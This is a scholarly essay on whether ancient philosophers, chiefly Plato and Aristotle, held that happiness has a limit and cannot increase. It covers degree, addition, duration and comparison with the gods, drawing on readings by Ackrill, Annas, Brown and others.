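# Ancient conceptions of happiness as complete and incapable of increase

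## What the ancients meant by happiness, and four ways it might increase

Several schools of ancient Greek and Roman philosophy held that happiness has a limit. Once a person reaches it, they thought, stronger pleasures and more possessions cannot make that person happier, and some said the same of a longer life. Plato's Academy and Aristotle accepted the idea, Epicurus and the Stoics defended its boldest versions, and Plotinus was still discussing it in the third century AD. Early modern writers such as Thomas Hobbes abandoned it.

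The question matters again because some philosophers, including Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, now argue that digital minds could be far better off than any human. If there is a point past which a life cannot go better, that may weaken their argument, though how much depends on the kind of limit.

### The final aim of a life

The Greek word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, combines "well" with "divinity" or "spirit", so a *eudaimon* person is literally one favoured by a god. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle never mentions this etymology in his ethical writings and treats the word as a mere substitute for "living well". The word does not name a mood, and its nearest English usage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Ethical Theory*, is "it was a happy time in my life; my work was going well", where the speaker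 may have no particular feeling in mind.

Annas (2004), in *Happiness as achievement*, shows how ordinary thinking leads to this notion. A student asks why she is getting out of bed. She is going to class, which she does to major in Spanish, which she does to get a job as a translator. Her answers become more general as she goes on, and they have to fit together because she has only one life. She cannot train to be a great ballet dancer and a lieutenant in the Marines at the same time. If she keeps asking, she arrives at some idea, however vague, of how she wants her life as a whole to go. The Greeks called this the *telos*, the end or final aim.

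In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives a more abstract reason for thinking that there is such an aim. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and our desire would be empty. Taken alone, this implies only that each chain of reasons stops somewhere, and different chains might stop in different places. Annas's point about having a single life to live is a better reason to think that they all stop in the same place.

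Aristotle reports that nearly everyone calls the final aim happiness, but that people disagree about what happiness is. Most take it to be something obvious such as pleasure, wealth or honour, and the same man will say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. O'Keefe (2015), in *Hedonistic Theories of Well Being in Antiquity*, calls the agreement "thin" because it covers only the label.

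The philosophers disagreed too, over some six centuries. Plato (c. 428–347 BC) founded the Academy in Athens around 387 BC. Aristotle (384–322 BC) spent twenty years there and later founded his own school, the Lyceum. Epicurus (341–270 BC) taught in a garden outside the city from about 306 BC, and around 300 BC Zeno of Citium began lecturing in the painted colonnade, or *stoa*, that gave the Stoics their name. Antiochus of Ascalon, who died about 68 BC, tried to return the Academy to what he took to be its original teaching. Plotinus (c. 205–270 AD) taught a new form of Platonism in Rome. Other schools included the Cyrenaics, hedonists who traced their school to Socrates' follower Aristippus, and the Pyrrhonian Sceptics, who took their name from Pyrrho (c. 365–270 BC).

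### What the theories have in common

Although the ancient schools disagreed widely about what happiness consists in, Smith (2026) argues in *The Rich Complexity of Eudaimonism* that they were discussing the same thing, and that their theories share a form with four features.

Happiness is partly objective. It depends on facts about human nature, and especially on the health of the soul, so a person can sincerely believe that she is happy and be wrong. Happiness is also partly felt. Happy people know that they have what is good for them and take joy in having it, so nobody is happy without noticing. Smith holds that happiness needs both the objective and the felt part.

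He adds that happiness is stable, so people do not gain and lose it from one day to the next. Lastly, people value it only for itself, and they want other things for its sake. Smith includes in this last feature what Aristotle called being complete and self-sufficient, which means roughly that a happy life lacks nothing.

The Sceptics fit this form less well than some other schools. They suspended judgement about what human nature is, so Smith has to rest their "objective" side on the weaker claim that they began by inquiring into nature and it appeared to them that people want tranquillity. O'Keefe divides the schools that Smith unites. He classes Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics as objectivists, because for them happiness consists wholly or mainly in virtue and its exercise, and Epicurus as a subjectivist, because for him it is pleasure. But the two scholars differ more in labels than in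 substance. Both describe an Epicurus who thinks that people go badly wrong about what will make them happy, and who advises them to drop the desire for fame and luxury rather than satisfy it. So even for Epicurus, happiness is not getting whatever one happens to want. If it were, a limit on happiness would be much harder to defend, since wants can multiply without end.

The Cyrenaics rejected the scheme. They held that the end is the particular pleasure, and that happiness is the sum of such pleasures, past, present and future. A sum can always take one more item, so it is hard to see what would limit happiness on this account. But the Cyrenaics also held that people want happiness only for the sake of the pleasures in it, and O'Keefe calls them the only ancient Greek ethicists who explicitly refused to make happiness the highest good.

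Smith's four features make it natural to believe that happiness has a limit, but they do not establish one, so each school had to argue for it from its own account of what happiness is. Sihvola (2008), in *Happiness in Ancient Philosophy*, comes close to inferring a limit from these features when he writes that our lives are as good as they can possibly become once we have reached Aristotle's final end. But a life can lack nothing in a weaker sense that leaves room for improvement. A house with sound walls, a roof and a stove lacks nothing that a house needs, and its owner may still put in a better kitchen. Stability does not imply a limit either, since a good reputation can be hard to lose and still grow.

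### Four questions in one

The question "can happiness increase?" combines four different questions, and a philosopher may answer yes to some and no to others. All four are about people who are already happy, not about whether or how unhappy people can become happy.

One question is whether happiness can increase in degree. Suppose a happy woman bites into a peach. If her pleasure were twice as strong and everything else stayed the same, would she be happier at that moment?

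Happiness might also increase by addition. Suppose a man has a good character, friends and enough to live on, and is happy. He then inherits a house by the sea. Is he now happier? If losing the house would leave him a little less happy, but still happy, then having it must have made him happier. Anyone who denies that such goods can add to happiness must therefore say that losing them either makes no difference to the man's happiness or ends it altogether.

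Happiness might also increase with duration. Two sisters live equally well, with the same character and enjoyments, but one dies at forty and the other at eighty. The second was certainly happy for longer, but the ancient writers disagree about whether she had more happiness or only the same happiness for more years.

Aristotle says that happiness requires a complete life, because one day does not make a person happy any more than one swallow makes a summer. This sets a minimum length, but it does not imply that every year beyond the minimum adds to happiness, just as a student who takes six years over a three-year degree still earns only one degree. According to Smith, the minimum exists because people need time to develop their abilities and exercise them well. He also holds that for all these schools a single day of living in harmony with one's nature is better than sixty years of instability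 or suffering. This implies that a short good life is better than a long bad one, but it does not settle whether two good days are better than one.

The last question is whether a happy god is happier than a happy human being. Nobody becomes happier in this case, but the question belongs with the others because a limit on one being's happiness is easily mistaken for a limit on everyone's. A thimble and a jug can both be full to the brim, yet the jug holds more. Similarly, even if no one can be more than completely happy, one being's complete happiness might still be greater than another's.

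Ancient writers recognised at least some of these distinctions. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives from the third century AD, gives an Epicurean division of happiness into two sorts. One is the highest possible, such as the gods enjoy, and it "cannot be augmented". The other admits "addition and subtraction of pleasures". This division includes both increase by addition and a difference between gods and others. It is puzzling, because Epicurus himself taught that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary but cannot grow.

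### Happiness and well-being

Philosophers today more often speak of well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as what is ultimately good *for* a person, as opposed to what is beautiful or morally admirable. This could also describe happiness in the Greek sense, and the encyclopedia counts Aristotelian theories as theories of well-being. The two notions differ mostly in how philosophers use them. Philosophers today speak of a person's level of well-being at a given time and of the total over a life. The level can fall below zero, as it does for someone in terrible and unending agony. Utilitarians also hold that morality requires only that total well-being be as large as possible.

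Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), one of the founders of utilitarianism, gave the simplest version. For him, a life is better the more pleasure it contains and worse the more pain, and the value of each experience depends chiefly on its intensity and duration. The answers to all four questions follow directly from this view. Stronger or longer pleasure means more happiness, a new possession adds whatever pleasure it brings, and a being that feels more pleasure than another is to that extent better off.

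The encyclopedia tests this view with a thought experiment. A soul in heaven may choose between a fulfilling human life of eighty years and the life of an oyster, which feels very faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains an amount of pleasure *H* and the oyster enjoys a small amount *e* each year, the oyster's total is greater after more than *H*/*e* years. Bentham therefore has to recommend the oyster's life if it is long enough, however small *e* is. Many people say they would refuse it at any length, but others accept the conclusion, and the encyclopedia does not treat the case as a refutation. Aristotle would not have needed this calculation. He says that we call neither an ox nor a horse happy, because no animal can take part in the activity in which happiness consists, so a longer life would not give an oyster any happiness.

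Some modern theories are more complex than Bentham's. John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) held that some pleasures are more valuable by nature, whatever their quantity, and some philosophers now think that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the totals are equal. But these theories still rank lives as better or worse, and a ranking need not have a top. The Greeks usually asked whether a person has reached the final aim. A person can be nearer to an aim or further from it, but it is not obvious what it would mean to have reached it more.

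The two notions also differ in whom they cover. On the most common modern view, a single account of well-being holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. The Greek notion of *eudaimonia* excluded animals but included the gods, whom Aristotle calls happy above all other beings. The encyclopedia is therefore too narrow when it says that *eudaimonia* seems to have belonged to human beings alone, on the grounds that few Greeks would have imagined the gods caring about any other creature. If the notion had not included the gods, the comparison between beings could hardly have arisen.

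Some scholars refuse to translate *eudaimonia* as "happiness" because it is neither a feeling nor quite the modern idea of well-being. The philosopher Wayne Sumner argues that in modern usage happiness is subjective by definition. On his view, a wife who never finds out that her husband is deceiving her can be perfectly happy, and if the ancients must deny this, they were talking about something else. Richard Kraut replies that there is one concept, with two rival views of what falls under it. Sihvola sides with Kraut, partly because the happy person, as the ancients conceived her, also enjoys her life, and partly because he doubts that modern people really hold the purely subjective view.

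For this doubt he relies on Annas, who describes a classroom exercise she borrowed from a former student, Kurt Meyers. Meyers asked his business ethics class what a happy life consisted of, and the students named things like a large salary, a nice house and an SUV. He then asked whether they would be happy if an unknown benefactor sent them enough money for all of it. Overwhelmingly they said no, and Annas reports the same answer from her own students. They had imagined earning these things. A show of hands in a seminar is weak evidence, and some students may have given the answer that sounded more respectable, but the exercise suggests that people who begin by listing possessions do not believe, when pressed, that the possessions would be enough. If they are right, whether adding a good makes a life happier depends partly on how the person came to have it.

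## Plato's Academy: unlimited pleasure and the good that needs nothing added

The idea of a limit on happiness goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation by W. R. M. Lamb), where Socrates illustrates it with an image of jars. He is arguing with Callicles, an Athenian with political ambitions, who thinks the best life consists in having large desires and satisfying them. When Socrates asks whether those who need nothing are happy, Callicles answers that in that case stones and corpses would be happiest.

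### Full jars and leaking jars

Socrates first tells a fable in which foolish people in the underworld carry water in a sieve and pour it into a leaking jar. The jar stands for the part of the soul that has desires, and it leaks because nothing satisfies it. The sieve stands for the soul of a thoughtless person, which holds nothing because it neither trusts nor remembers. Callicles is unmoved, so Socrates offers a second image. Two men each own many jars for wine, honey, milk and other things, all scarce and hard to obtain. One man's jars are sound, and once he has filled them he stops worrying about them. The other man's jars leak, and he must fill them day and night or suffer extreme distress.

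O'Reilly (2019), in *Planning for Pleasure*, argues that Plato deliberately changed the second image, which commentators have tended to treat as a repetition of the first. The change makes the case for a limit clearer, because the two men have equally scarce supplies and equally hard work, and differ only in whether their jars can ever be full.

Callicles prefers the leaking jars. He says that a man who has filled up feels neither joy nor pain and so lives like a stone, whereas a pleasant life consists in "the largest possible amount of inflow". This is a good reply, because Socrates has described a man who is free from trouble without showing that he enjoys anything. If pleasure occurs only while a jar is filling, a man whose jars are full feels no pleasure.

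Plato has Socrates answer that a large inflow requires a large outflow, and therefore large holes. Callicles is now recommending the life of a plover, a bird reputed to drink water and then eject it. According to *Gorgias 494a6* (2008), a short note on the bird, Socrates is returning the insult about the stone, since a plover's life is not a human life either. The image also shows a drawback of Callicles' view, that a person can increase his pleasure only by increasing his need. Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching all his life. Callicles says that he could, but when Socrates moves on to sexual pleasures that Athenians considered disgraceful, he protests at the topic, where a more stubborn hedonist would have said yes again.

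### A life that needs nothing more

Plato returned to the question in a late dialogue, the *Philebus* (1925 translation by Harold North Fowler). Philebus holds that pleasure is the good, but leaves his friend Protarchus to defend the claim. Socrates at first defends wisdom instead. The nineteenth-century historian Grote explains in *Plato, and the Other Companions of Sokrates* that throughout the dialogue, the good is what a person must possess to be happy.

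Before they compare the two candidates, Socrates and Protarchus agree that the good must be perfect (*teleon*, a form of the word that Aristotle later used for "complete") and sufficient, and that every creature that knows it pursues it. Near the end of the dialogue, Plato explains that sufficiency means that a living being that always and in every way possesses the good needs nothing more.

Socrates then separates pleasure from thought to see whether either is sufficient alone. Protarchus says that he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. Socrates reminds him that this life contains no thought. Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself, remember past pleasures, or be able to work out that he would enjoy anything in the future. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster, and Protarchus is speechless. Protarchus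 also rejects a life of perfect knowledge without any pleasure or pain, and says that everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and thought. Since each of the separate lives needs something more, neither pleasure nor thought is the good.

*Attitudinal Pleasure in Plato's Philebus* (Sommerville 2019) traces a difficulty in this passage through several earlier scholars. Protarchus cannot want thought as a means to more pleasure, because the oyster already has the greatest pleasures by hypothesis. Thought might instead be a second good with its own value, but Sommerville objects that this does not explain why Socrates mentions only thoughts about the oyster's own pleasures, and never its ignorance of mathematics or distant planets. He suggests that Protarchus instead changes his mind about what pleasure is, and now thinks that a human pleasure includes both the feeling and an attitude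 of enjoying it. O'Reilly similarly reads the passage as a *reductio*, which draws an absurd result from the hypothesis that a life could be most pleasant without any thought.

These readings give the hedonist a reply. If the oyster lacks part of what makes a human pleasure a pleasure, then adding thought to its life adds pleasure, and the example does not show that pleasure needs anything besides itself. Grote had already defended Philebus in a similar way. He argued that someone who says pleasure is the good may claim every variety of it, including self-esteem and a sense of security about the future, while the oyster has only the pleasures of sense. Grote is right that the oyster does not refute this kind of hedonist. A harder test would give Protarchus all of these pleasures but make his beliefs about himself false. If he still wanted the truth, he would want something other than pleasure.

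### Pleasure without a limit

Socrates next divides things into kinds. The hotter and the colder belong to the unlimited, because they always allow for more and less, and anything that settles at a definite quantity has stopped getting hotter or colder. Numbers and ratios, such as the equal and the double, belong to limit. Health, music and mild weather arise when limit combines with the unlimited, as when a musician picks out definite notes from the continuous range between high and low. Socrates places the combined life of pleasure and thought in this mixed class.

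Socrates then asks Philebus whether pleasure has a limit. Philebus says that it has none, and that it must be unlimited in number and degree to be wholly good. So for Philebus, pleasure is the good partly because there is always more of it to be had. Socrates replies that pain is unlimited too, so the lack of a limit cannot be what makes pleasure good.

The reply is fair, but it does not show that an unlimited thing cannot be the good. Philebus could say that having no limit makes a good thing better and a bad thing worse. The earlier agreement that the good is sufficient causes him more trouble. If a person can always have more pleasure, and more is always better, then no amount is enough.

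Plato did not think that every pleasure is like this. Later in the *Philebus*, Socrates describes pleasures that relieve no felt lack, such as those of simple shapes and colours, clear notes, some smells, and learning that does not begin from a painful hunger for knowledge. He says that these pleasures have measure, whereas intense ones do not. Just as a little pure white is whiter than a great deal of mixed white, a small pleasure without pain is pleasanter than a great one that contains pain. This supplies the answer to Callicles that the *Gorgias* lacked, since a man whose jars are full can still enjoy a clear note. It also suggests a different sort of maximum, because a white with no trace of another colour cannot be made whiter by adding more of it.

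Socrates also borrows a theory from some unnamed "clever people", who hold that pleasure is always a process of coming to be. A process is always for the sake of what it produces, as shipbuilding is for the sake of ships. So if pleasure is a process, it is for the sake of something else and cannot be the final aim. Socrates adds that this theory makes ridiculous those people who would not want to live without hunger and thirst because they would miss the relief, which is very nearly Callicles' position. But the theory fits eating when hungry much better than hearing a clear note, so it is hard to reconcile with the pure pleasures that Socrates has just described.

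### Eudoxus and the argument from addition

Eudoxus (c. 408–c. 355 BC), a mathematician and astronomer, was the most distinguished defender of pleasure in Plato's circle. According to Warren's *Aristotle on Speusippus on Eudoxus on Pleasure* (2009), Eudoxus probably debated pleasure with Plato and Plato's nephew Speusippus. This debate is probably the background to the *Philebus*, though most of its details have not survived. Aristotle gives the main report of Eudoxus' arguments in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He remarks that people accepted them more because of Eudoxus' character than on their merits. Eudoxus was unusually self-controlled, so nobody suspected him of speaking out of love of pleasure.

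One of Eudoxus' arguments is that all animals, rational or not, pursue pleasure. Each animal finds what is good for it, as it finds its food, so what they all pursue must be the good. Warren points out that Eudoxus does not claim that animals pursue *only* pleasure, which leaves a gap in the argument. Plato's test in the *Philebus* is narrower because it concerns creatures that *know* the good, so an oyster's pursuit of pleasure is evidence for Eudoxus but would not have persuaded Socrates.

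Eudoxus also argues from addition, in steps that Wolfsdorf (2020) sets out in *Aristotle on Pleasure and Ἐνέργεια*. What increases the good is the good. Adding pleasure to any good, such as a just or temperate action, makes it more choiceworthy. What is choiceworthy is good (Wolfsdorf supplies this step). Therefore pleasure is good. Suppose two people keep a difficult promise and only one of them enjoys doing so. Eudoxus thinks the enjoyable action is more worth choosing, and pleasure is the only difference between the two.

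Aristotle objects that this shows only that pleasure is *a* good, because any good is more worth choosing together with another good than by itself. He adds that Plato used a similar argument to show that pleasure is not *the* good. The pleasant life is more desirable with wisdom than without it, and no addition can make the good more desirable. The rule behind the dispute is this:

If adding something to X yields something better than X alone, X is not the good.

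Both arguments start from the fact that some combinations are better than their parts. Eudoxus argues that pleasure is a good because it improves justice, while Plato argues that pleasure is not the good because wisdom improves it. These conclusions are compatible, but Eudoxus may have meant something stronger. In another translation of Aristotle's Book 10, he holds that the good can be increased "only by itself". If that is true and pleasure increases the good, then pleasure is the good. But then the good can increase, which Plato denies.

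### What the rule assumes

Plato's rule assumes that the good cannot be improved. In the *Philebus*, Socrates asks whether the good is sufficient, and Protarchus says "Of course". The rule does follow if "the good" means the best thing that anyone could have, because if an addition made it better, it was not the best. But this does not show that there is a best thing, just as defining "the greatest whole number" does not show that there is one. If a life can always be made better, the rule implies that nothing is the good. Aristotle sees that something more is needed. After stating the rule, he asks what good human beings can share in that no addition can improve, and elsewhere he answers that it is happiness.

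Aristotle's version of the rule is also stronger than the condition Socrates first lays down. Socrates rejects a life that *needs* something, while Plato, as Aristotle reports him, rejects anything that an addition would *improve*. The oyster's life needs something, but a pleasant and thoughtful life might need nothing and still go slightly better with a garden. The *Philebus* does not separate these two conditions, because Socrates moves from what a life needs to which life people would prefer.

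If adding a garden would improve the combined life, then by the stronger rule that life is not the good either. Socrates says that we should look for the good *in* the combined life, as we might look for a man by first finding out where he lives, but he does not quite say that this life is the good. He also says that mind is closer than pleasure to whatever makes this life good. Perhaps what makes it good is the right proportion of its ingredients. More salt does not improve a soup that already has enough, so a well-proportioned life might be complete in a way that a collection of pleasures is not. Plato would then need to show that happiness depends on proportion and does not simply grow as goods are added.

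The rule as Plato uses it mainly concerns increase by addition. It excludes increase in degree only if "adding something" includes adding more of the same thing, and Socrates never compares a long happy life with a short one. The dialogue's comparison between beings is puzzling. Socrates and Protarchus agree that a life without pleasure is not desirable for any living being, but they later agree that the most godlike life contains neither pleasure nor pain. Sommerville treats this as an apparent inconsistency. Perhaps pleasure completes a human life but would add nothing to a god's.

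The rule is a problem for hedonists who think, as Philebus does, that more pleasure is always better. If pleasure is the good, then the good can always be improved, which the rule forbids. A hedonist who accepts the rule must either deny that pleasure is unlimited or give up the claim that it is the good. Epicurus argued that pleasure has a limit, which it reaches once all pain has gone.

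## Aristotle: happiness as complete and self-sufficient

Aristotle agreed with Plato that no addition can improve the good, and he identified the good with happiness. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that happiness is complete, self-sufficient and more choiceworthy than anything else. These claims seem to imply that happiness cannot increase. Yet in the same work he says that great good luck makes a life more blessed, and that people who contemplate more are happier. Whether he contradicts himself depends largely on one sentence in Book I, chapter 7, whose meaning scholars still dispute.

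### Degrees of completeness

In chapter 7, Aristotle begins from the fact that people have many ends. They choose some of them, such as wealth and flutes, for the sake of something else, so not every end is complete. The highest good is evidently complete, he says, and if several ends are complete, it must be the most complete of them.

He then explains how one end can be more complete than another. Flutes come lowest, because we want them for what we can do with them. Honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues come higher, because we would choose each of them even if nothing came of it. But we also choose them because we expect them to make us happy. Happiness comes highest, because nobody chooses it for the sake of honour, pleasure or anything else.

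Plato might have objected to this ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle assumes that if we want one thing for the sake of a second, the second is better. In the *Republic*, Plato gives the highest place to goods that we want both for themselves and for their results. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, suspects that Aristotle thought usefulness was beneath the dignity of the most godlike activities.

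Even if we accept the ranking, it doesn't limit how much of the highest end, happiness, a person can have, because it orders ends by people's reasons for choosing them. Bentham could agree that people want pleasure only for itself and still hold that more of it is always better.

In chapter 7 Aristotle defines completeness only by how we choose. This is easy to miss because the Greek word *teleion* has other senses. Wolfsdorf cites a passage of the *Metaphysics* where Aristotle calls a thing complete if none of its parts is missing, or if nothing of its kind could surpass it, as when a flute-player lacks nothing in skill. If happiness were complete in the way such a flute-player is, it could not get any better.

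### Lacking in nothing

Aristotle next argues from self-sufficiency. A thing is self-sufficient if, taken by itself, it "makes life desirable and lacking in nothing", and he thinks happiness does this. Because he holds that human beings are born for citizenship, he means enough for a man together with his parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, not enough for a man living alone. This group needs a limit, since friends have friends of their own, but Aristotle leaves the question of where to set it for later.

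A person can lack nothing by having a great deal or by needing very little. Lesley Brown (2022), in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle*, collects Greek examples of both. In Thucydides, Pericles boasts that Athens is fully self-sufficient for war and peace, and Aristotle calls a territory self-sufficient when it bears every kind of produce. In Xenophon, Socrates is self-sufficient because he lives on almost nothing. Brown points out a similar contrast in Aristotle's ethics. In Book 1 a self-sufficient life includes a family and a city. In Book 10 Aristotle calls contemplation the most self-sufficient activity, because a just man needs other people to treat justly, whereas a philosopher can contemplate alone.

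Eric Brown, in *Aristotle on the Choice of Lives*, concludes that Aristotle has two concepts of self-sufficiency and in Book 10 relies on the solitary one he had set aside in Book 1. Gasser-Wingate, in *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation*, thinks one concept is enough. On his account, an activity is self-sufficient to the extent that its success depends on the person doing it and not on luck or outside help.

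Gasser-Wingate also has to explain why self-sufficiency seems to be all or nothing in Book 1 but a matter of degree in Book 10. He compares being self-sufficient to being tall, which means having enough height. Human happiness would then count as self-sufficient either because it is highly self-sufficient or because it is as self-sufficient as any human activity could be. He offers these as alternatives, but only the second implies that human happiness cannot become more self-sufficient.

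"Lacking in nothing" cannot mean having every good. Gasser-Wingate points out that Aristotle plainly does not expect a happy person to have experienced every possible pleasure or won every honour. On one view, happiness is a combination of many goods, and a happy person has enough of each. On another, happiness is virtuous activity alone, and a person who has it lacks nothing *significant*, because nothing is more worth having. Gasser-Wingate argues that the definition of self-sufficiency fits both views, so the dispute depends on what Aristotle says next.

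### Adding a small good to happiness

Aristotle adds that happiness is more worth choosing than anything else, "without being counted as one good thing among others". If we counted it this way, adding even the smallest good would clearly make it more desirable, since the addition would produce a larger amount of good, which is always more desirable.

Let *H* be a woman's happiness, and let *g* be some small good, such as an evening of flute music. Three claims each seem plausible, and Aristotle appears to accept at least the first two:

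1. If something does not already contain a good, then adding that good makes it more choiceworthy.
2. Adding *g* to *H* does not make *H* more choiceworthy.
3. *H* does not already contain *g*.

These claims cannot all be true. The first and third imply that *H* and *g* together are more choiceworthy than *H* alone, which contradicts the second. There are three main ways to read Aristotle's sentence, and each requires rejecting one of the claims.

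Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, gives up the third. He argues that happiness is the most complete end because it *includes* all the ends that we want for themselves. We play golf for its own sake and also for the sake of happiness, because playing golf is part of a happy life, not a means to it. Ackrill compares happiness to a breakfast of bacon, eggs and tomatoes, which is better than any of the three alone. On this reading nobody can add *g* to *H*, because *H* already includes *g*. Scholars call this conception of happiness "inclusive", a term from Hardie.

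On the rival reading, happiness is a single good, namely virtuous activity or perhaps its best form, contemplation. Hardie calls this a "dominant" end. He thinks that the sentence about counting should have led Aristotle to the inclusive view, but that Aristotle's explicit doctrine makes philosophy the supreme end. Others who take happiness to be a single good see no such conflict, including Richard Kraut, and Heinaman in *Eudaimonia and Self-sufficiency in the Nicomachean Ethics* (1988).

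If happiness is a single good, the evening of music is not part of it, so a defender of this reading must give up one of the other two claims. The defender could say that the first claim does not apply to happiness. Other goods matter because of what they contribute to happiness, so adding them to it counts the same value twice. Lawrence (1997), in *Nonaggregatability, Inclusiveness, and the Theory of Focal Value*, names the idea that happiness does not belong in such sums.

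The other option is to give up the second claim. Happiness would then be more choiceworthy than any other single good, but happiness and music together would be better still, just as a string quartet can play more than its best player can alone.

The Greek permits this reading because Aristotle wrote only a participle. Ross translates it as "if it were so counted", which suggests that Aristotle thinks such counting is a mistake, but it could equally mean "when we do count it so". Aristotle would then be telling his readers how to compare happiness with other goods, and admitting that happiness together with other goods can be greater than happiness alone.

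### What each reading explains badly

The *Magna Moralia*, a shorter treatise on ethics that may be by Aristotle or by a later follower, also bears on the dispute. It argues that when we look for the best good, it would be absurd to count that good along with the others. Happiness consists of many goods and is nothing apart from them, so if we counted it as one more good, it would turn out to be better than itself.

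This is the best evidence for Ackrill, since it shows that someone close to Aristotle explained the ban on counting by saying that happiness is a whole made of goods. But the author is discussing how to compare happiness with its own parts, not whether a happy person could gain something more. A little later he says that happiness lies in living in accordance with the virtues, so the "many goods" may all be goods of the soul, and a musical evening need not be one of them.

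In the *Topics*, a manual for debaters, Aristotle gives the rule that more good things are more desirable than fewer, with an exception. If we value one thing for the sake of another, the two together are no more desirable than the second alone. Recovering one's health and being healthy are together no more desirable than being healthy, because people want to recover only in order to be healthy. The rule also appears in the *Rhetoric*, with the condition that the larger number of goods must include the smaller.

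The exception in the *Topics* only partly supports the view that happiness cannot be added to other goods. It clearly covers flutes, which we want for the sake of something else. It is less clear that it covers honour and pleasure, because Aristotle says that we would choose them even if they led to nothing. If honour is worth having apart from what it contributes to happiness, then counting it alongside happiness does not seem to count the same value twice. The *Topics* also contains an example in which happiness together with something that is not good is more desirable than justice together with courage. Aristotle does add happiness to something else there, though in a book of debating tactics this may not reveal much about his own view.

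A passage in Book 10 is a worse problem for the view that happiness plus another good can be more desirable than happiness alone. Aristotle there follows Plato and says in his own voice that nothing can be the good if adding something good in itself makes it more desirable. It is hard to see why he would say this if he thought that happiness could be made more desirable in this way.

Ackrill's reading fits Book 10 well, but it makes happiness either impossible to reach or possible to improve. If happiness includes every particular good, nobody has ever been happy, since everyone has missed some good, such as a concert. If it includes only enough of every *kind* of good, a happy woman who has already heard some music still lacks the good of another evening of it. Ackrill's comparison with a breakfast of bacon, eggs and tomatoes has the same problem, since a person who has eaten all three may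 still want a second egg.

Ackrill's reading is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Book 1. Aristotle goes on to define happiness as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue and, if there are several virtues, with "the best and most complete". Ackrill replies that "complete virtue" means all the virtues together, as it does in the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other treatise on the subject. But all the virtues together do not include goods such as music or money. Eric Brown, in *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity*, follows the definition through the next five chapters, where Aristotle compares it with common opinions about happiness. Brown finds that Aristotle repeatedly says these opinions confirm the definition and never widens it to include other goods.

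On balance, the single-good reading fits Aristotle's definition better. The most defensible version of it does not count happiness as one good to be added to others. This rules out increase by addition, at least for goods that matter only because they help people to live virtuously, but not increase in degree. If happiness is an activity, a person might do more of it or do it better, and Aristotle does not deny this in chapter 7.

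### Good luck and the fall of Priam

In chapter 8 Aristotle admits that happiness also needs external goods, because it is hard or impossible to do fine things without tools such as friends, wealth and political power. Lacking certain other things, such as good birth, good children and good looks, "takes the lustre" from happiness. He thinks a man who is very ugly, or alone and childless, is not very likely to be happy.

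Readers often take this as a second way external goods matter, apart from their use as tools. Eric Brown argues from the Greek connecting words that both points explain why people cannot act well without external goods. He suggests that the second point is psychological. A virtuous person values things correctly, so she wishes for good friends and thriving children even though she cannot bring them about by choice. When she loses them, she becomes less able to choose and act well. On this account, the death of a friend damages happiness by damaging the activity that happiness consists in.

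If external goods matter only through activity, then having more of them helps only up to a point. Aristotle says this in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1999 edition of Ross's translation). A happy person needs bodily goods, external goods and luck so that nothing gets in the way of her activity, but too much luck also gets in the way, and then perhaps we should no longer call it good luck. For example, a man who inherits a house by the sea may spend so much time repairing its roof that he neglects his friends. In the *Politics* Aristotle makes the same point about all external goods, arguing that they are instruments and that too much of any instrument is useless or harmful.

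But below that limit luck can make a difference, as Aristotle explains in Book 1, chapter 10. The Athenian statesman Solon had advised people to call no one happy until he was dead, since anyone's luck may change. Aristotle replies that happiness is more stable than luck, because virtuous activity is the most lasting thing in human life. Minor good or bad luck makes no significant difference. Many great successes make a life more blessed, because they adorn it and a good person uses them well. Many great disasters crush and spoil happiness, because they bring pain and prevent much activity.

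Aristotle's example is Priam, the king of Troy, who lived prosperously into old age and then lost his sons and his city. Aristotle says that a happy man who met with Priam's misfortunes would not be blessed, but would not become wretched either, since he would never do anything hateful or mean. He would make the best of what he had, as a good shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the leather people give him. If he became happy again, it would take a long time and many great achievements.

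Aristotle's shoemaker analogy suggests that additional external goods can indirectly increase the degree of a person's happiness. A shoemaker can use the same skill to make better shoes from better leather, and a person of the same character may perform finer actions with better luck. For example, wealth allows a generous woman to build a hospital when she could otherwise only share her bread.

Someone who thinks happiness cannot increase might distinguish being happy (*eudaimon*) from being blessed (*makarios*), so that great luck makes a happy person more blessed but not happier. Jimenez likewise distinguishes evils that destroy or hinder happiness from those that tarnish the joy of the blessed. But Aristotle often uses the two words together or interchangeably. When he says that one day does not make a man "blessed and happy", he is clearly describing a single achievement. And if luck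 makes a life more blessed partly by giving a person fine things to do, it also increases the activity that Aristotle calls happiness.

### A complete life

According to Eric Brown, Aristotle's requirement of a complete life concerns time and does not indirectly bring in external goods. If happiness is virtuous activity, one might naturally ask whether a person could have all of it in a single afternoon. Brown thinks Aristotle is answering this question, and that his answer is that even a whole day gives a person only part of happiness. Brown adds that Aristotle should have argued for this, since other Greek philosophers held that a short time is enough.

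Aristotle also leaves it unclear how long a complete life is. If it is a whole lifetime, Solon was nearly right. But he is willing to call a living man happy if the man acts virtuously and has enough external goods, provided that this will continue for a complete life. In Book 10 Aristotle repeats that contemplation will be complete happiness only if it lasts for a complete length of life, because nothing about happiness is incomplete.

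This leaves open whether an eighty-year-old has had more happiness than someone who lived equally well and died at sixty. Aristotle's remark about Plato's Form of the Good might suggest that she has not. He says that the Form would not be any more good for being eternal, since a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that lasts a day. This is a good reason to deny that time improves the quality of happiness. But someone who values happiness might still want more days of it, even if the extra days make it no better.

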